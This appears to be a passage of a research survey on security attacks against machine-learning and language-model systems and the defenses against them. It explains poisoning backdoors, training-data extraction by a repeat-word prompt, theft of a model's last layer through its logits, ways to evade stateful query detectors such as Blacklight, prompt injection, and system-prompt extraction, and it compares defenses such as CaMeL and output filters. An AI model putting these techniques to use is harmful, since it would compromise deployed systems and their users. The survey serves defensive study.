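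About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. A larger model therefore gave no extra protection against this backdoor. Many people had expected larger models to be harder to poison because they assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data.

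Gibberish is a mild result, however, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would make a model leak secrets. The researchers also put the documents directly into their own training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters. Both poisoning studies are demonstrations with no known victims.

Dataset publishers can stop the expired-domain attack by including each picture's checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. A downloader then rejects anything that differs from the original. Checksums don't help if the material was malicious when the publisher first collected it. A developer may still be able to remove a backdoor after training. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues planted backdoors in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and as few as 500 steps of further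 training removed them. Customers who could only send prompts to the model had no effective defense.

### Extracting training data

Language models memorize some of their training text word for word, and an attacker can try to recover it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted gigabytes of such text from models with public weights. Known methods worked because those models continue whatever text they receive. ChatGPT was harder to attack because its later training had taught it to answer like an assistant.

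Researchers found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it sometimes drifted into unrelated text after many repetitions, and part of that text was an exact copy of training data. ChatGPT copied training data 150 times as often under this attack as in normal use. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages with about $200 worth of queries. The attack puts people at risk if their contact details or private writing were in the training data, but it was carried out by researchers, who reported it to OpenAI before publishing.

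OpenAI has since restricted requests to repeat a word endlessly. That blocks one way of extracting memorized text, but the text is still in the weights. A filter that blocks exact copies isn't enough either. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues got around a perfect filter of this kind by asking for the text in a slightly different style.

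A filter that blocks outputs matching the training data can create a new leak, because an attacker whose guess is blocked learns that it appears in that data. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues used such a filter to reconstruct private cryptographic keys that the model itself had not memorized.

### Stealing part of a model

A company that sells access to a model keeps the model's weights secret, but the model's answers contain information about them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

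The last layer turns the model's internal vector h, which has d numbers, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W h

The matrix W has one row per token and d columns. A vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens, while d was only 1,024 for Ada. Every list of 50,000 logits that the model can produce is therefore a weighted sum of the same 1,024 columns. If an attacker collects the logits for, say, 2,000 different prompts, they will vary in only 1,024 independent directions. The attacker can find d by counting these directions with a standard calculation called singular value decomposition.

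The attacker can also use the directions to recover W, up to multiplication on the right by an unknown invertible matrix A. The layer WA with the internal vector A⁻¹h gives the same logits as W with h, so the attacker can't tell from the outputs which layer the model uses.

The companies' interfaces normally returned only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, not the full list of logits. They also let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers could work out every logit by raising each token's score in turn until that token appeared among the returned ones.

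The researchers also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that copying its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The harm was limited because one layer is far from a working copy of a model. The companies lost a technical secret, but only to researchers demonstrating the attack.

### How these attacks differ from pixel attacks

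Fooling a CIFAR-10 network usually harms nobody. The network belongs to a researcher, the images come from a public test set, and the attacker has the weights because the threat model assumes access to them. EchoLeak, by contrast, affected a product that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024. Its victims would have been identifiable companies, and the attacker needed only to be able to send them an email.

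The success of these attacks is also easier to verify than that of most jailbreaks. Stolen data appears in the attacker's server log, transfers of money are recorded on the blockchain, and the model's owner can compare a stolen layer with the real one.

The four kinds of attack have these features to different degrees. The 250-document backdoor involved no product and no victim, and nobody has estimated what the secrecy of a model's last layer is worth. Whether an attack has these features doesn't depend on whether it uses images or text, since the phishing pages with cropped logos had a real target and real victims, while many jailbreak benchmarks have neither.

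### Should research follow such attacks?

One reason to favor practical attacks is that they lead companies to fix their products, while breaking another image defense from a conference paper rarely changes any product. Microsoft and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their assistants, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the work on model stealing.

Studying real systems also corrects mistaken assumptions about how difficult an attack is. Studies of black-box attacks on classifiers usually count all queries equally. But a moderation system may suspend an account that keeps uploading forbidden pictures, so a flagged query is much worse for the attacker than an accepted one. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2024), Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr designed attacks that make up to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, often with many more queries in total. An attack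 that needs few queries overall may therefore be useless in practice if too many of them are flagged. *Preprocessors Matter!* (2023), by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, showed that a single processing step in front of a classifier made leading query attacks up to seven times less effective, until the attacker used a few hundred queries to work out what the step was.

The first argument for studying simple problems is that researchers can repeat experiments on them, which they can't do with closed products. Once Microsoft had patched EchoLeak, for example, nobody outside the company could use it to compare two defenses. Researchers who attack products also mostly report the attempts that worked. A fixed problem such as CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 is artificial, but researchers have used it to expose dozens of inflated robustness figures.

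Research limited to attacks that criminals already use would also come late and set too low a standard for defenses. A model that resists 92% of the injections now on the web has passed an easy test. Google found that attackers had not yet taken up the methods published in 2025, which suggests that researchers were ahead of them, at least on the open web. Companies could fix EchoLeak and ShadowLeak before any known theft because someone had looked for flaws that nobody was exploiting.

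Studying practical attacks and using precise, repeatable tests are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. The model-stealing attack targeted a commercial product, and its success could still be measured exactly. AgentDojo already provides a repeatable test for prompt injection. Such a test is worth keeping if progress on it carries over to real products. Progress on robustness to small pixel changes mostly hasn't, which is a good reason to start from practical attacks when designing simplified tests.

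An agent with long-term memory can read a planted instruction in one session and act on it weeks later. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions. Chu classified the papers alone, so a few may be in the wrong category. The survey cites one attack that planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate using only ordinary queries. Without a shared benchmark, developers have no standard way to show that their defenses stop these attacks.

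## Can a system be secure when its model can be fooled?

A system can be secure against particular harms even if an attacker controls everything its model writes, as long as ordinary code outside the model prevents those harms. An agent with no tool for transferring money can't transfer any, whatever a planted email gets its model to write. Security engineers have built other software on this principle for decades. They assume some part will fail, give each part only the access it needs (least privilege), and restrict where sensitive data can go (information flow control). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for building agents the same way. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on the model to distinguish instructions from data.

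This approach protects only against the harms that the designer thought to block, and it usually makes the system less useful.

### Watching the queries to an image classifier

An attacker without a classifier's weights may need hundreds or thousands of queries to alter one picture so that it fools the classifier. The company that runs the classifier sees every query, so it can limit the number per account or look for long runs of nearly identical pictures.

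*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a way to detect these attacks from an account's queries. The system stores each account's recent queries. A small neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers, so that slightly rotated or shifted copies get similar numbers. For each new query, the system finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the company cancels the account.

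In tests on CIFAR-10, one attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. Another needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate because the system needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison. An attacker would therefore have to open hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter a single picture. Attacks that disguised each query, for example by rotating or brightening the picture, still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

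Newer attacks need far fewer queries and accounts. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) that the Square Attack beat the same defense 98% of the time, using an average of 67 queries and two accounts. Their attacker had an easier task, since any wrong label would do and the classifier also revealed its probabilities. But even an attack that aimed for a particular label needed only 18 accounts. A plain limit on queries has the same weakness, because an attacker can get around it for the cost of extra accounts.

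Blacklight, a later defense, compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects any that are too similar. It divides a picture into short strips of pixels, rounds their values and stores a code for each strip. Many matching codes indicate an attack. Standard attacks never succeeded against it, but Feng and colleagues realized that an attacker can learn something about the similarity test from each rejection. Their attack first sends pictures with different amounts of random noise and uses binary search to find the smallest amount that usually gets through. It then runs a standard query attack with that much noise and tries a new random variation whenever the system rejects a query.

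Adapting one attack raised its success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 99%. The adapted attack needed about 1,500 queries, compared with 900 on an undefended classifier. For every combination of dataset and query-rejecting defense in the study, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. At commercial prices, the extra queries would cost at most about $18 per picture.

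A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. When Feng and colleagues tightened Blacklight's threshold, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary pictures, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper bounds on how much a broad class of such detectors can catch at a given false-alarm rate.

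Some honest customers also send long runs of similar pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found that stills from fixed cameras caused most of Blacklight's false alarms in their tests. Tuning Blacklight to stop these alarms reduced the share of attack queries it caught on ImageNet from 91% to 54%. They also evaded Blacklight by changing one pixel in every strip, which changes the strip's code. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight detected none of the paper's randomized attacks.

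Lee and colleagues propose a detector that also tracks the classifier's scores over time. During an attack, the score for the original label tends to drift as the attacker makes progress, while scores for camera stills show no such trend. In their ImageNet tests, the detector caught nearly all attack queries with 6% false alarms. They report that it also withstood Feng and colleagues' attack, but that attack was designed to get past similarity checks. An attacker who knew about the new check could also try to hide the trend in the scores.

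No detector of this type can stop an attacker who uses a substitute model to prepare an adversarial image and submits it only once. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested combining their detector with adversarial training against transferred examples.

### A second sensor and human review

Even when a picture fools the classifier on the first try, a second source of information can catch the error. A car, for example, can compare the speed limit its camera reads with the one stored in its map, and obey the lower of the two. If an altered sign fools the camera 30% of the time and the map is wrong for 1% of signs, both fail only 0.3% of the time, provided the failures are independent. Two cameras running similar networks would give much less protection, because one altered sign could fool both.

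Attackers can also design an input to pass the second check. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied agents that find buttons on a screenshot, and considered having a second, different model confirm each location. To fool the second model, they optimized the pixels of an advertisement so that the first model would give a plausible explanation along with the wrong location.

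Human review helps only with the cases that reach a person, and the phishing detector described earlier sent analysts only the pages it was unsure about. A company can also have people check a random sample, or every decision above a certain value, but this takes more labor.

### One email request through CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind for language models is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

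*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Suppose an attacker has sent the user a calendar invitation containing an instruction to forward the user's latest password-reset email to an outside address.

The planning model sees the user's request but not the calendar. It writes a short program, here in simplified form, using an address for John from a trusted source:

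```
events = read_calendar(today)
schedule = ask_reader("Write these up as a list", events)
send_email(to=john_address, body=schedule)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. After reading the calendar, it labels the data with where it came from and who may read it.

On the second line, the interpreter passes the events to the other model, the quarantined model. This model may follow the attacker's instruction, but it has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter stores that value under the name "schedule" and labels it based on the calendar data's labels. The planning model never receives the text, so the text can't change the plan.

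Before sending the email, the interpreter checks it against a policy, a short piece of Python code that receives the requested action, its details and their labels, and allows or denies the action. A policy for email might require that the address come from a trusted source and that the recipient have permission to read everything in the message. John's address passes, but if the schedule includes a confidential appointment that John isn't allowed to see, the policy blocks the email.

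The password-reset email is safe because no line of the program opens the inbox. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction the attacker puts in the calendar could still change the body of the message John receives, for example to give the wrong time for a meeting.

Policies matter most when the plan depends on untrusted data. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program searches a chat channel for Bob's email address and sends Bob a message. An attacker could post a false address in the channel and receive the message without changing the plan. A policy that rejects addresses from untrusted sources would prevent this, but would also block the message when the address is really Bob's.

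### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add an action to the plan. Like a mathematical certificate for a classifier, this guarantee doesn't depend on how hard anyone has tried to break the system. But it holds only if the interpreter has no exploitable bugs and the user's request contains no text from an attacker. The planning model reads the whole request, including anything the user pastes into it.

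Whether the data is protected depends on the policies. EchoLeak sent out internal details in an image's URL, so a policy could have stopped it only if the application treated loading an image as an action to check.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing system, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace. The paper also tested Progent, which applies fixed rules to an agent's tool calls.

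| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 195 of 629 (31.0%) | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| Progent | 24 of 629 (3.8%) | 337 of 629 (53.6%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 (0.6%) | 356 of 629 (56.6%) | 59 of 97 (60.8%) |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only half as many ordinary tasks as the other two. A competitor adapted CaMeL's code for this test, so the result may understate how useful CaMeL can be. Small details of the setup also affect the result. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that CaMeL's planning model must write the code that processes a tool's output before seeing any of that output. An ordinary agent can look at the output and adjust. CaMeL therefore needs a full description of each tool's output format, which AgentDojo's standard descriptions leave out.

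### Screens and command lines

CaMeL's policies work best with tools that have a clear meaning, such as "send email". A mouse click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has no access to the screen, so its plans have to cover many possibilities. They averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

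On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, this version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers still couldn't add actions, but they could influence which of the planned branches the agent followed. For example, if a plan included a step to close any cookie notice, an attacker could make an advertisement look like one, and the agent would click on it and land on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They left out data policies because a policy can't distinguish a good click from a bad one without information about what is on the screen.

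Command lines present a similar difficulty. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent on agents that run shell commands, using five models and 200 combinations of attack and task in each test. Neither control clearly reduced the attacks' success rate. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with task-completion data. These results apply only to the paper's own adaptations of the two controls, but they show that copying a secure design's general structure is not enough to get its security guarantee.

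### Nine defenses for a secret

Application code can also check what a model writes before anyone receives it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The chatbot and the attacker both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five most successful and rewrote them for the next round. It also tried new approaches from a list of more than 40.

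They scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to how much of the system prompt it revealed, with 0.3 for each secret. The table shows how long each defense lasted before a reply scored at least 0.9. No test ran longer than 500 rounds.

| Defense | Rounds until a score of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening user messages with fixed patterns and a model | 39 |
| Telling the model not to reveal secrets | 49 |
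| Marking user messages as data | 84 |
| Giving the system prompt priority over the user | 247 |
| Repeating the security rules before and after the message | 277 |
| All defenses except the output filter | Not reached (highest score 0.1) |
| Output filter | Not reached (no leaks) |
| All defenses, including the output filter | Not reached (no leaks) |

The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing part of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report more than 20,000 attacks in all, including 15,000 against the two setups with this filter, with no leaks. The total is unclear, because they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.

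The filter's perfect score was nearly guaranteed, because the scoring program looked for exact pieces of the system prompt and the filter blocked replies that contained them. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reply that spelled a secret out letter by letter or in a simple code could get past the filter without counting as a leak. Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, conducted the study with a coauthor from the University of Michigan, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

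A known secret is also unusually easy to protect because the program can search for an exact string, which it can't do for a misleading summary or a payment that the user didn't want. Using code instead of a model was not enough. The defense that screened incoming messages also included fixed patterns, but it was the first of the added defenses to fail, because attackers can phrase a request in endless ways. Where possible, it is safer to keep the secret out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

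Their broader conclusion, that application code should enforce security rules, has support elsewhere. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that OWASP, which publishes widely used security guidelines, requires application logic or a policy engine to decide what an agent may access.

### Can prompt injection be eliminated?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that a system can be secure when its model can be fooled. In December 2025 it published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. SQL injection is an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. But a language model receives both in a single sequence of tokens, so David C considers it very possible that nobody will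 ever fully prevent prompt injection.

The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an attacker may always be able to trick it into misusing its authority. It recommends limiting the damage with safeguards that don't rely on a model. For example, while a model processes a stranger's email, it should have no more access than the stranger would. The article also recommends logging failed actions, because attackers usually need several tries. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may not be suitable for it.

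OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem may never be fully solved. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers at Google and IBM, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defenses rely on current language models. Anthropic's low figures for Claude Opus 5 don't contradict this, because they can't rule out a new attack that works.

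### What containment costs

Containment works best when an agent has a narrow job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend designing agents so that the untrusted text they read can't trigger any harmful action. The simplest way is to have the model choose from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a customer their last order or the password settings, and never read the result. An agent that collects invoices can have a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could then be mistaken for an invoice, but it couldn't make the agent send other files.

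These designs give up much of what makes agents attractive. An agent with a fixed plan can't follow instructions it finds along the way, even harmless ones. For example, it can't carry out the tasks listed in an email, even if the user asks it to, because untrusted text would then determine its actions.

The extra checks also take time and computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the median task used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with an unprotected agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that reviewing ten emails can take more than ten seconds. In its internal tests, reusing plans for common requests and processing structured data with ordinary code cut the delay by up to half.

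Someone also has to write policies that stop attacks without blocking legitimate work, and update them when tools or staff change. CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail near the end. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before it runs. It can enforce a rule such as "never disconnect a computer without approval" on every possible path, and it sends a failed plan back to the planning model for repair. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

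Designers often have the system ask the user to approve difficult cases. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, though they give no figures. Suppose an agent asks for approval ten times a day and encounters one attack a year. Its user will see about 3,650 requests a year, only one of them dangerous, and will probably stop reading them carefully. Approval is more useful for rare, high-stakes actions, such as a payment to a new recipient, especially if the request shows the exact recipient and amount the program will use, not the model's description of them.
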